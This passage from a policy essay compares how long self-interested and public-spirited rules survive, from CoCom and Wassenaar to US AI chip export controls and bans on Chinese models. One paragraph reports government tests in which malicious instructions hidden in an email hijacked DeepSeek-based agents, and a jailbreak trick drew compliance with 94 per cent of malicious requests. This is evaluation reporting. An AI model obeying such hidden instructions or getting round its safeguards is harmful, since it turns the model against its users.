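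By 1993 CoCom's member governments were giving Russia aid and encouraging their companies to invest there, so treating Russia as the enemy made little sense. The Clinton administration wanted a successor that would restrict sales to countries such as Iran and North Korea, but its allies would not accept another American veto. CoCom closed on 31 March 1994.

### National discretion under Wassenaar

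CoCom's replacement, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began in 1996 with 33 members, including Russia, and now has 42. The members still agree on common lists, but each government decides whether to allow a particular sale. Members tell one another about some of the exports they refuse. For certain goods, a member that approves essentially the same sale that another has refused must report it, but only afterwards. Under CoCom, the government that refused could have prevented the sale.

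In *Export Controls* (2002), the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the Wassenaar Arrangement had not affected China's ability to buy chip-making equipment. The United States was the only member concerned about those purchases. American companies could lose sales to Japanese or European competitors without this slowing China down.

The arrangement does retain consensus for adding new technologies to its lists, so any member, including Russia, can block an addition. Since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, several Western members have introduced matching national controls outside the arrangement on quantum computers and other new technologies.

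The main US export-control statute expired in 1994, but presidents kept the controls going for most of the next 24 years by repeatedly declaring a national emergency. Congress passed a permanent replacement in 2018, when its main worry was China. Although CoCom, the committee that coordinated Western export controls, had closed, the US licensing offices and legal powers were still available for use against a new rival.

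### Legal form and the cost of repeal

CoCom was the easiest of these rules to end. It had no treaty to renounce, so no legislature had to vote on its closure. It also needed the continuing consent of all its members, so allies that disliked the veto could withdraw their consent. The Jackson-Vanik amendment has no expiry date, so it remains in force for each country until Congress passes a law to release that country permanently.

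An executive order is much easier to undo than a statute, as the history of job discrimination rules shows. In 1965 President Johnson ordered federal contractors to take active steps to hire minorities. When aides to President Reagan proposed weakening the order in 1985, the National Association of Manufacturers defended it. Large companies had built personnel departments around the requirements, which is roughly what Coate and Morris would predict. Reagan left the order unchanged, but President Trump revoked it on his own authority in January 2025. The statutory ban on job discrimination remains, because only Congress can repeal it.

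The stakes for American exporters, not legal form, explain why Congress released Russia but not Uzbekistan from the Jackson-Vanik amendment. The United States sold nearly $11 billion of goods to Russia in 2012 but only $285 million to Uzbekistan, according to the Congressional Research Service. Exporters had a strong reason to lobby for Russia's release, and human rights advocates had enough influence to obtain the Magnitsky Act in return.

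Nobody had a comparable reason to save CoCom. Its benefits were spread across the Western public, while its costs fell on exporters who knew exactly which sales they had lost. This was what Oye and Maxwell call an Olsonian situation, and only a shared fear of the Soviet Union had kept it stable. Export controls can protect a domestic industry if they preserve its technological lead, but most companies under CoCom expected to earn more by exporting.

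The Voting Rights Act had the most committed defenders, because repeal would have hurt millions of people who could vote. Members of Congress who depended on those voters had good reason to renew it, whatever they thought of America's image abroad. Supreme Court justices serve for life and do not depend on voters. The act's supporters could overturn the Court's 1980 ruling because it interpreted a statute, which Congress could rewrite. The 2026 ruling rests partly on the Constitution, which leaves Congress much less room to respond. Congress could still pass race-neutral rules for drawing districts. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but they would need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

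## Do self-interested rules last longer than public-spirited ones?

The Voting Rights Act stayed strong for decades after its diplomatic value faded, while CoCom closed within three years of the Soviet collapse. Case histories can explain why one rule lasted and another failed, but we need survival rates to judge whether self-interested rules last longer than public-spirited ones. If governments still enforced six in ten self-interested rules 20 years after adopting them, that would be a good record if only three in ten public-spirited rules lasted as long, but a poor one if nine in ten did. Nobody seems to have measured either rate, although there is good research on how long American laws last in general, and some on governments that adopted rules to win a reward and then received it.

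### Reforms without a powerful sponsor

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik followed six American reforms after Congress had passed them. *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman 2008) describes them as made on behalf of the general public, without the support of powerful interest groups and often against their opposition. The outcomes below come mainly from *Reinventing Reform*, Kamarck's review of the book. Kamarck had run the Clinton administration's programme to streamline government, including its purchasing.

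| Reform | Aim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Airline deregulation, 1978 | Let airlines compete | Survived |
| Tax reform, 1986 | Lower tax rates and fewer tax breaks | Partly reversed |
| Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act, 1988 | Better health insurance for the elderly, at their own expense | Repealed in 1989 |
| Acid-rain trading, 1990 | Cut sulphur pollution cheaply | Survived |
| Purchasing reform, 1990s | Simplify what the government buys and how | New methods survived, but officials became cautious again |
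| Farm reform, 1996 | Reduce subsidies | Large subsidies returned by 2002 |

Patashnik picked a few prominent reforms, so this isn't a survival rate for public-spirited laws. Several of the reforms also took money or privileges away from well-organised groups, which most safety rules don't do to the same extent. Acid-rain trading is the only environmental rule among them. Since the book appeared, stricter regulations and cheap natural gas have pushed emissions so far below the cap that the allowances are worth very little.

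The Tax Reform Act of 1986 cut the top individual income tax rate from 50 per cent to 28 and abolished or restricted many tax breaks. By 1993 the top rate was back up to 39.6 per cent. *The Promise and Limits of Fundamental Tax Reform* (Mehrotra and Bayer, 2019) reports that tax breaks fell from 8.7 per cent of GDP in 1986 to 6 per cent in 1988, then rose to 7.5 per cent by 2002. Congress had reversed slightly more than half of each reduction.

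Tax breaks increased partly because higher tax rates made existing breaks more valuable. A $1,000 deduction saves a taxpayer $280 at a rate of 28 per cent and $396 at 39.6 per cent. Congress also created new breaks. By 2005 it had changed the tax code more than 15,000 times, according to a presidential panel that Kamarck quotes.

Patashnik's explanation is that the Act changed the tax code without changing how Congress makes tax law. Members of a few committees could still hand out tax breaks, and the Act did nothing to "raise the political transaction costs" of doing so. In the summer of 1986, the economist Milton Friedman had predicted that lobbyists would get the old loopholes back and invent new ones.

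Mehrotra and Bayer think public opinion and the budget also mattered. In 1990, 37 per cent of Americans believed the Act had made the tax system less fair. The federal deficit grew from $150 billion in 1987 to $221 billion in 1990, and Congress was under pressure to reduce it. The deficit is a good explanation for the higher rates, but it can't explain the new tax breaks, because they made it larger. Patashnik's account explains the tax breaks better.

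Airline deregulation also threatened an organised industry, yet it lasted. From 1938, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided where American airlines could fly and what they could charge. The Cato Institute, which favours deregulation, notes that the existing airlines had welcomed the board because they wanted protection from "destructive competition". In 1978 Congress voted to end these controls and close the board, which shut at the end of 1984. Airlines that wanted protection again would then have had to persuade Congress to set up a new agency.

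By then, new airlines had entered the market, and the old ones had reorganised their routes around large hub airports. Some of the old airlines later went bankrupt. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that policies tend to last when they lead people and companies to make investments that are hard to reverse, and when they divide or weaken opponents. This is close to Coate and Morris's theory, but it applies to a reform most of the industry had originally opposed.

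Public-spirited rules can therefore gain self-interested defenders after they pass. The opposite happened with the ban on forced-labour goods, a protectionist measure that campaigners against human trafficking later took up. If such shifts are common, a rule's durability may depend less on why it was adopted than on who has a stake in it ten or twenty years later.

### How often Congress repeals its laws

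Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, followed the federal domestic programmes that Congress created between 1971 and 2003. They found that Congress often restructured or ended programmes, especially when its partisan make-up had changed a lot since it created them. In the Niskanen Center interview, Patashnik says that a programme has a 4 to 5 per cent chance of changing or ending in each year of its first decade, and a 1 per cent chance of ending. At the first rate, more than a third of programmes would change or end within ten years. About 15 per cent end within 20 years.

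Jordan Ragusa, another political scientist, studied laws instead of programmes. Ragusa took a standard list of landmark laws from 1951 to 2006 and recorded when Congress formally repealed any part of them (*The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”*, LegBranch, 2010). The risk of repeal rose for about ten years after a law passed and then declined. It was 25 per cent lower when the two parties shared control of the government, and 20 per cent lower when the party that had passed the law still held at least one chamber.

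Ragusa counts a law as repealed if Congress repeals "any part" of it, which is a low bar. In August 2010, Ragusa estimated a 52 per cent chance that Congress would repeal some of President Obama's new health-care law in its next two-year term if Republicans won only the House. The estimate was high largely because the law was so long, with perhaps 1,300 separate provisions. Republicans won only the House, and in April 2011 Congress repealed a requirement that businesses report more of their purchases to the tax authorities. This counts as a repeal by Ragusa's measure, though it left almost all of the law in place.

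Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, studied which significant laws Congress later amended. They found that laws passed by diverse coalitions were less durable than those passed by strong, unified coalitions, which could entrench the policies they wanted. Court actions and later changes in political conditions also affected how likely a law was to be amended.

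Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead later reached a seemingly opposite result. According to Patashnik in the Niskanen Center interview, they found that Congress is more likely to repeal a law that one party passed alone than a law that half of each party supported. Their research draws on a list of 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, which they introduced in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*. Repeals are most common when a united party returns to power after a long time in the minority, according to LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015).

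Both findings could be right. A compromise may leave many details for later Congresses to fix, so they keep amending it. A law that one party forces through angers the other, which may try to repeal it once it has the votes.

Neither finding tests Yandle's claim that rules last when bootleggers and Baptists both want them, because these scholars measured divisions between parties or chambers, and a coalition of coal miners and environmentalists can belong entirely to one party. None of the studies recorded who expected to profit from a law, so none can compare self-interested rules with others. The programmes Berry and colleagues studied also mostly hand out money, so they are a poor guide to what happens to safety rules.

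The studies' methods would also misclassify some of the outcomes that matter most here. A count of repeals would miss the years when customs officers did not use the forced-labour import ban, and would then record a repeal in 2016, when Congress strengthened the ban by deleting an exception.

Even the finding that laws are less likely to be repealed after ten years has two possible explanations. Patashnik thinks that a new law needs time to build support, but it may be that the weakest laws disappear early. Suppose half of all rules are fragile, with a 10 per cent chance of repeal each year, and half are sturdy, with a 1 per cent chance. The average risk among surviving rules falls from 5.5 per cent to 3.5 per cent after ten years because most of the fragile rules have gone, even though the risk to each individual rule has stayed the same.

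### Joining the European Union

Another way to study motives is to look at governments that adopted rules to get an outside reward and see what they did once they had it. Eight post-communist countries joined the European Union on 1 May 2004. To get in, they had to adopt a large body of EU law, including rules on pollution, workplace safety and discrimination. Many scholars expected them to comply less strictly once the EU could no longer refuse to admit them.

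In *After Conditionality* (2008), the political scientist Ulrich Sedelmeier compared how often EU members had faced proceedings for breaking EU law. In the first four years after the new members joined, virtually all of them did better than virtually all of the old members. One possible reason is that before joining, they had built up the staff and procedures to pass EU laws quickly, and they kept using them afterwards.

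These figures reflect the text of the laws more than their effects. The European Commission can easily see when a government misses a deadline for passing a law, but it is much harder to see whether factory inspectors enforce it. Gerda Falkner and Oliver Treib (2008) examined EU social legislation in four of the new members and found that governments had put it into national law but often failed to apply it.

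The EU also kept some of its leverage over members. It could still take them to court and fine them, and they wanted a good reputation in later negotiations, so we can't credit their good record to habit or conviction alone.

### Courts in Hungary and Poland

The EU had less leverage over judicial independence. It could insist on independent courts before a country joined, but it can suspend a member's voting rights afterwards only if the other members all agree that the country has seriously and persistently violated the EU's values. Hungary and Poland could each block such a finding against the other.

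Viktor Orbán's party won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010. The new government cut short the term of the Supreme Court's president and lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which forced out more than 200 of them. In Poland, the Law and Justice party took control of the constitutional court after winning the 2015 election, then gave parliament the power to choose most members of the council that nominates judges.

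The EU's remaining tools had some effect. Its Court of Justice ruled against the Hungarian retirement law in 2012, but many of the judges never got their old positions back. Poland reversed a similar purge of its Supreme Court in 2018 after the court intervened. In 2021 the court fined Poland €1 million a day for keeping a disciplinary body that could punish judges for their rulings, and Poland replaced that body the next year. The EU also withheld billions of euros from both countries.

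This is better explained by accession removing an obstacle than by governments abandoning a rule after collecting the reward. Removing the obstacle mattered only where a party with a large enough majority wanted to control the courts. The timing only partly fits the reward explanation, since Hungary waited six years after joining and Poland eleven, and most of the other countries that joined with them kept reasonably independent courts. Hungary's constitutional court also began work in 1990, before the country had applied to join, so the reward cannot have been the only reason for it.

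### Russia's moratorium on executions

Russia is a clearer case, because the reward was the main reason for the rule and later disappeared altogether. When Russia joined the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, in February 1996, it promised to stop executing prisoners and to abolish the death penalty within three years. Executions continued for several months and then stopped. Parliament never abolished the death penalty, and most Russians have usually supported it in polls.

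Russia's Constitutional Court kept the moratorium going. In 1999 it barred death sentences until defendants in every region could have a jury trial. Chechnya, the last region without juries, was due to introduce them in 2010. In November 2009 the court ruled that death sentences would remain barred anyway, partly because Russia had made international commitments and people had come to rely on them.

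The Council of Europe expelled Russia in March 2022, three weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Dmitry Medvedev, a former president, had already suggested that a break with the organisation would be a good opportunity to bring back the death penalty. Other politicians demanded its return after gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near Moscow in March 2024. But three years after the expulsion, Russia had not resumed judicial executions.

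The moratorium has therefore outlasted the reward, though only by a few years. Judicial independence probably doesn't explain much of its survival, since the Constitutional Court rarely opposes President Putin on anything important. It may help that nobody makes money from executions. The death penalty has many supporters, but they have little to gain personally, so they are unlikely to lobby as hard as the strawberry growers who wanted to keep using methyl bromide.

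The moratorium also covers less than it seems to. In June 2022 a court in Russian-occupied Donetsk, which had its own death penalty, sentenced two British men and a Moroccan to death for fighting for Ukraine. They went free in a prisoner exchange that September. United Nations monitors have documented many cases of Russian soldiers killing Ukrainian prisoners of war without trial.

### Three kinds of selection bias

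Famous rules are a poor sample because people tend to write about the ones that lasted. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that government programmes seem immortal only because we notice the survivors. Suppose 40 of 100 self-interested rules last, and historians write about 20 of these but only 6 of the 60 that fail. A reader of all 26 histories would conclude that 77 per cent of such rules last.

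Self-interest may also be easier to discover after a rule has ended, because companies no longer have a reason to hide how much they gained and former officials can speak more freely. Suppose that 60 of 100 self-interested rules fail and 40 last, and that researchers learn the true motive for 45 of the failures but only 10 of the survivors. Only 18 per cent of the 55 rules they identify as self-interested will have lasted, compared with 40 per cent of all 100. They will probably also count the other 30 survivors as public-spirited, which makes public-spirited rules look more durable than they are.

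Sponsors' choices about which rules to back are harder to correct for. A company is more likely to spend money on a rule that it expects to last, since a rule that Congress will soon repeal isn't worth much. DuPont, for example, backed limits on CFCs only when strict regulation already seemed likely. If companies are good at picking rules that are likely to last, the rules they back will last longer even if their support has no effect.

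But the rules that need companies' backing may be the ones with the least support from everyone else. A rule with overwhelming public support can pass without companies' help, so it would not count as self-interested here. Self-interested rules may therefore be more fragile once their sponsor stops backing them. Nobody knows which of these effects is larger.

### How to settle the question

A convincing study would begin with a complete list of the safety and environmental rules a government adopted over a fixed period, such as 1970 to 2000, including forgotten ones. One group of researchers would judge the motive for each rule using only documents from before its adoption, without knowing what happened to it later. Another group would track each rule's text and enforcement separately, without knowing the motives.

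The researchers would then need to establish when each sponsor stopped gaining from its rule, preferably because of an event unrelated to the rule. Cheaper rail freight, for example, reduced the protection that the scrubber requirement gave to eastern coal mines without changing the case for clean air. They would compare each rule with a public-spirited rule of the same age and legal form, with similar costs. Age matters because a rule that loses its sponsor after 20 years has already survived the decade when it was most at risk, so comparing it with a new rule would make it look more durable than it is.

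A study comparing the two kinds of rule would have to be large. If 15 per cent of public-spirited rules and 30 per cent of self-interested ones end within 20 years, researchers would need about 120 of each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Working out the motives behind 240 rules, many of them obscure, could take a team years of archival work, which may be why nobody has done such a study.

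## How have AI rules tied to the US-China rivalry held up?

The oldest major American AI rule aimed at China dates from October 2022, and the rivalry behind it continues, so it is too early to know whether such rules last once their original motive is gone. So far, they have not been very steady. The US government has loosened its limits on chip sales to China almost as often as it has tightened them, and it dropped one major rule two days before companies had to comply.

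Politicians invoke China in arguments about rules that have little else in common:

| Rule | What it does | Is it a safety rule? | How China comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | Keep the best AI chips, and the machines that make them, from Chinese companies | Hardly; it is a denial rule | As the main target |
| Limits on Chinese models | Keep models such as DeepSeek's off government systems | Partly, because they protect government data | As the reason for the ban |
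| Testing of American frontier models | Lets the government or outside auditors look for dangerous abilities | Yes | Mostly as a reason to keep the rules light |

The chip controls affect only who has the chips, and do not require anyone to test a model or make it behave better. They may still make AI safer, as supporters sometimes argue, by keeping dangerous abilities from a hostile government.

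### Chip controls from 2022 to 2025

AI companies train and run their models on specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. The main changes to the export rules are these:

| Date | Change | Direction | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences required to sell advanced chips to China | Tighter | Military and technological rivalry |
| October 2023 | Limits redrawn, and extended to Chinese companies' units abroad | Tighter | Chips designed to fit under the old limits |
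| January 2025 | Worldwide licensing (the "diffusion rule") | Tighter | Fear of diversion through other countries |
| May 2025 | Diffusion rule abandoned | Looser | Protests from industry and allies |
| July–August 2025 | Sales of Nvidia's H20 chip allowed again | Looser | Lobbying, trade talks and revenue |
| November 2025 | Rule on blacklisted companies' affiliates suspended | Looser | Trade truce |
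| January 2026 | Sales of the stronger H200 considered case by case | Looser | Lobbying and revenue |
| November 2026 | Remote access restricted | Tighter | Smuggling and a scandal |

The export controls of 7 October 2022 covered advanced computing chips, the computers that contain them and the equipment for making them, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The bureau (BIS) is the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports. Officials made both a military and a human-rights argument, citing China's use of advanced computing in weapons and in the surveillance of its own people.

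Nvidia responded by designing slower versions of its chips that it could sell to China without a licence. A year later, BIS redrew the limits to cover those versions and began to require a licence for sales to Chinese companies' units in other countries. Some exporters were apparently unaware of the second change. In May 2026, two and a half years after it took effect, BIS issued its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) to clarify that the requirement applied.

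The Biden administration published the diffusion rule a week before leaving office in January 2025. It would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere, with easy terms for close allies and quotas for most other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted a "trusted technology ecosystem" that kept advanced AI away from foreign adversaries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

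The diffusion rule was also the closest thing to a safety rule in the chip controls. It set security standards for data centres abroad and restricted exports of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* explains that the restriction applied to closed models, whose weights are not public, if they were trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations. Open models were exempt.

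Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes protests from industry and American allies, many of whom objected to their place in the lower tier. BIS did not formally remove most of the rule until November 2026, so it remained law for 18 months without being enforced, and exporters could not be sure which parts still applied.

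### Sales to China resume

Nvidia designed its H20 chip to comply with the 2023 export limits. The Trump administration began to require a licence for it in April 2025 but changed its mind in July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump in person. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a deal over Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from selling such chips to China. It's hard to say which of these three causes mattered most, because all were at work within two months.

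Trade talks explain the next reversal better. At the end of September 2025, BIS extended its export controls to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. China soon tightened its own controls on rare earths, which American manufacturers need. Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, then agreed to a truce in which both sides suspended their new measures. The US suspended its ownership rule, which had been in force for about six weeks, from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

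In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, and that the government would take 25 per cent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. The bureau used to refuse applications for such sales by default, but now considers each on its merits.

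The new policy covers chips with a "total processing performance" (TPP) of up to 21,000. TPP is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip performs each second, multiplied by the size in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. BIS set the limit just above the TPP of AMD's comparable chip, the MI325X. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are well over the limit.

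Exporters must also show that American customers will not have to wait longer for their chips. They may ship China at most half as many of a given chip as they have shipped to American customers. The buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment.

That laboratory checks only that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claims, so this isn't a test of AI safety. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the testing requirement helps the government collect money on these sales through a tariff instead. Chips made in Taiwan must now enter the United States for testing before they go to China, and Trump imposed a 25 per cent import tariff on such chips in the same week. The Treasury therefore has a financial interest in a looser rule.

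BIS justified the change as necessary to maintain American "technological superiority", which is also the usual argument for banning the sales. People who fear China's progress in AI can disagree about whether to deny China American chips or keep it dependent on them. Huang has long argued for keeping China dependent, which also benefits Nvidia because it sells the chips.

Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s anyway and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). It still made $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips.

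### The rule of November 2026

Export controls traditionally apply when goods cross a border or change hands, so a Chinese AI company that could not buy advanced chips could still rent them over the internet from a data centre in Malaysia. In 2025, Representative Michael Lawler introduced a bill to close this well-known gap, and the House passed it, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

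BIS closed much of the gap itself in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule counts a company as based wherever it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

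"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H200s. Data centres that share their work over a network count as one. Suppose a Japanese company runs two linked data centres, and each uses 400 H200s to serve Chinese customers. Each provides about 6.3 million TPP, which is under the threshold, but together they provide 12.7 million, so the chips need a licence. The rule also applies if the company buys the chips for Japanese customers and later rents them to Chinese ones. Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence.

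BIS also required licences for sales to five countries that are not under an arms embargo: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Lutnick found that these countries posed a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Buyers based in the United States are generally exempt, but the exporter must report the sale.

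This exemption gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage, because they can equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. But American companies may be easier to police, and they still need a licence if they serve enough Chinese customers. As with menthol cigarettes, we can't infer officials' motives from the exemption alone.

The same rule abolished the unenforced control on model weights. BIS kept the worldwide reach of its chip controls, so the part of the diffusion rule that most resembled a safety measure disappeared while much of the machinery for denying chips to China survived. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the new rule entirely as a way to stop people circumventing existing restrictions. ("Super intelligence"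 is the administration's new name for AI.)

### Did the Megaspeed scandal cause it?

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. In November 2026, Huang resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run the company. BIS announced its new rule the following week.

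Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of acting too late on Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. If Trump was right, the trade truce weakened enforcement of the chip controls without any change to their text. The Commerce and Justice departments replied with a list of steps they had taken since 2024. But BIS, unusually for an agency, announced in its own press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the new rule and directed BIS to issue it.

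The scandal probably explains the rule's timing better than its content. Officials could hardly have written its 132 pages in a week, and Morrison Foerster notes that exporters had expected some of the changes. The trade talks did not stop the administration from issuing the rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi for the third time that year.

Huang, back as chief executive, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He told the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Huang maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked why the government had let Nvidia put its profits ahead of national security for years (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before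 the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

Data-centre companies may now resist the rule, because many of them built or expanded in Southeast Asia when renting to Chinese customers seemed legal. They can send comments to BIS until 19 January 2027. Coate and Morris's argument about investment applies here to the absence of a rule, since a few years without one can create companies that depend on not having it.

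### Chip controls in the defence bill

BIS can rewrite its chip rules quickly because export controls are exempt from the usual requirements for advance notice and public comment. The licensing policy for the H200 changed without a vote or a hearing. Members of Congress who want firmer limits have therefore tried to put them into the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

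In October 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. Senator Jim Banks, one of its lead sponsors, promoted it as both a boost to American competitiveness and a curb on exports, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Passes AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia, AMD to China* (2025). Microsoft, a major buyer of these chips, supported the bill. Nvidia opposed it, and in December negotiators left it out of the defence bill, which Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) called a massive win for the company. Six weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made priority for American customers a condition of selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China.

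Trump's decision to allow those sales provoked a second attempt. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act that same December. It would let Congress review chip sales to adversaries the way it reviews arms sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). The committee approved the bill in January 2026 and added a ban on selling Blackwell chips to China for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026).

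By July, senators had put a version of this bill into their draft of the defence bill, along with two others, and had shortened the Blackwell ban to 18 months. An article that the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026) reproduces says the technology industry strongly opposed all three:

- The AI Overwatch Act contains the Blackwell ban and gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It also covers remote access.
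- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chip-making machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, giving their governments 150 days to adopt matching controls.

The MATCH Act is meant to level competition between American and foreign toolmakers by placing limits on foreign firms' sales to China similar to those American firms already face. It would also pressure allies in a way that has been difficult since CoCom closed. ASML expects about 20 per cent of its revenue this year to come from China, so the Dutch government has good reason to object. Negotiators have already softened the bill to let ASML service restricted machines in China with American permission.

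Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott endorsed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December. Faisal writes that Scott's was the last approval the negotiators needed. Congress had not voted on the final defence bill by 4 December.

The Blackwell ban would be harder to reverse than a BIS rule, because the president could not lift it alone. But if it became law this month and Congress kept the minimum period, it would expire in mid-2028, while Trump was still in office. The H200 would remain subject to case-by-case review, though Congress could block individual licences.

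Nvidia's position has also shifted. Banks complained at the hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill and now claimed to support it. Huang said he didn't recall the comment. That week Nvidia also announced that some foreign customers would have to install software that helps the American government track Nvidia's chips. This may be the tactical support that Hacker and Pierson describe, so it doesn't show that Nvidia wanted these laws.

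### Chinese models in government

The Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025. Within weeks Texas, New York and Virginia had banned it from state government devices, and several federal agencies banned it from theirs. The defence act Trump signed in December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems, with some exceptions for purposes such as research. A broader bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, would keep models from China and other adversaries out of the whole federal government. Ordinary Americans and private companies may still use Chinese models.

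The government's main evidence comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with several American ones. In one test, testers hid malicious instructions in material an AI agent had to read, such as an email. Agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the instructions as agents running the American models. When testers used a common trick to get round the safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

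These are real safety problems, and a government has good reason to keep such a model away from its email. DeepSeek's own app also sends users' data to China. But the bans depend on where a model comes from rather than how it behaves in CAISI's tests. They would still cover a Chinese model that passed every test, but not an American model that failed. The WTO's judges objected to the American ban on clove cigarettes for a similar reason.

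American AI companies stand to gain from the bans. In March 2025 OpenAI, which competes with DeepSeek, suggested that the United States and its allies ban Chinese models that threaten users' privacy and security. But Texas had acted well before that, and most governments are wary of putting their data within reach of a rival state, so the bans would probably have passed without OpenAI.

Nobody has repealed any of the main bans on government use of Chinese models, and few people have a reason to try. The bans cause government employees little inconvenience because they can use American models instead. A general ban would be harder to maintain because many American start-ups build their products on Chinese models to save money.

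CAISI has changed more than the bans have. Biden's administration created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, to study the risks of advanced AI in general. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and told it to concentrate on national security, including the risks of foreign models. An institution with a public-spirited purpose thus acquired a competitive one, the reverse of what happened to the forced-labour ban. The change may have helped it survive under Trump, who opposed much of Biden's AI policy. CAISI can still test American models, as its predecessor began doing in 2024 under agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

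### The secret testing framework

In October 2023 Biden ordered the developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests to the government. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, which gave it a national-security basis. Trump revoked it less than 15 months later, on his first day back in office in January 2025.

Federal testing returned in a weaker form on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed an order asking companies to voluntarily show the government powerful new models before releasing them. A White House official confirmed in August that the framework for these reviews was final but would not describe it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration discussed it with large technology companies the next day. It had still not published the framework in September, CBS News' *White House framework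 for testing AI models remains hidden* reports.

Most of what the public knows about the White House's framework for vetting AI models comes from leaks. Three people familiar with it told Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, that it addresses cybersecurity risks and covers the best models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Open models are exempt. According to the article, the administration was trying to limit security risks without regulating so heavily that the United States lost the technological race to China.

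Rivalry with China therefore seems to have weakened this rule more than it inspired it. Exempting open models would be a strange way to handicap Chinese developers, because most leading Chinese models are open. The exemption has some practical justification, since open models are less capable than the best closed ones and a Chinese company is unlikely to volunteer for an American security review. But it is hard to justify on safety grounds in the long run, because a company can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous but cannot recall an open one once people have downloaded the weights.

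In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the AI review framework. They argued that secrecy favours the biggest companies, which have seen the rules, while others have to guess. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of its discussions.

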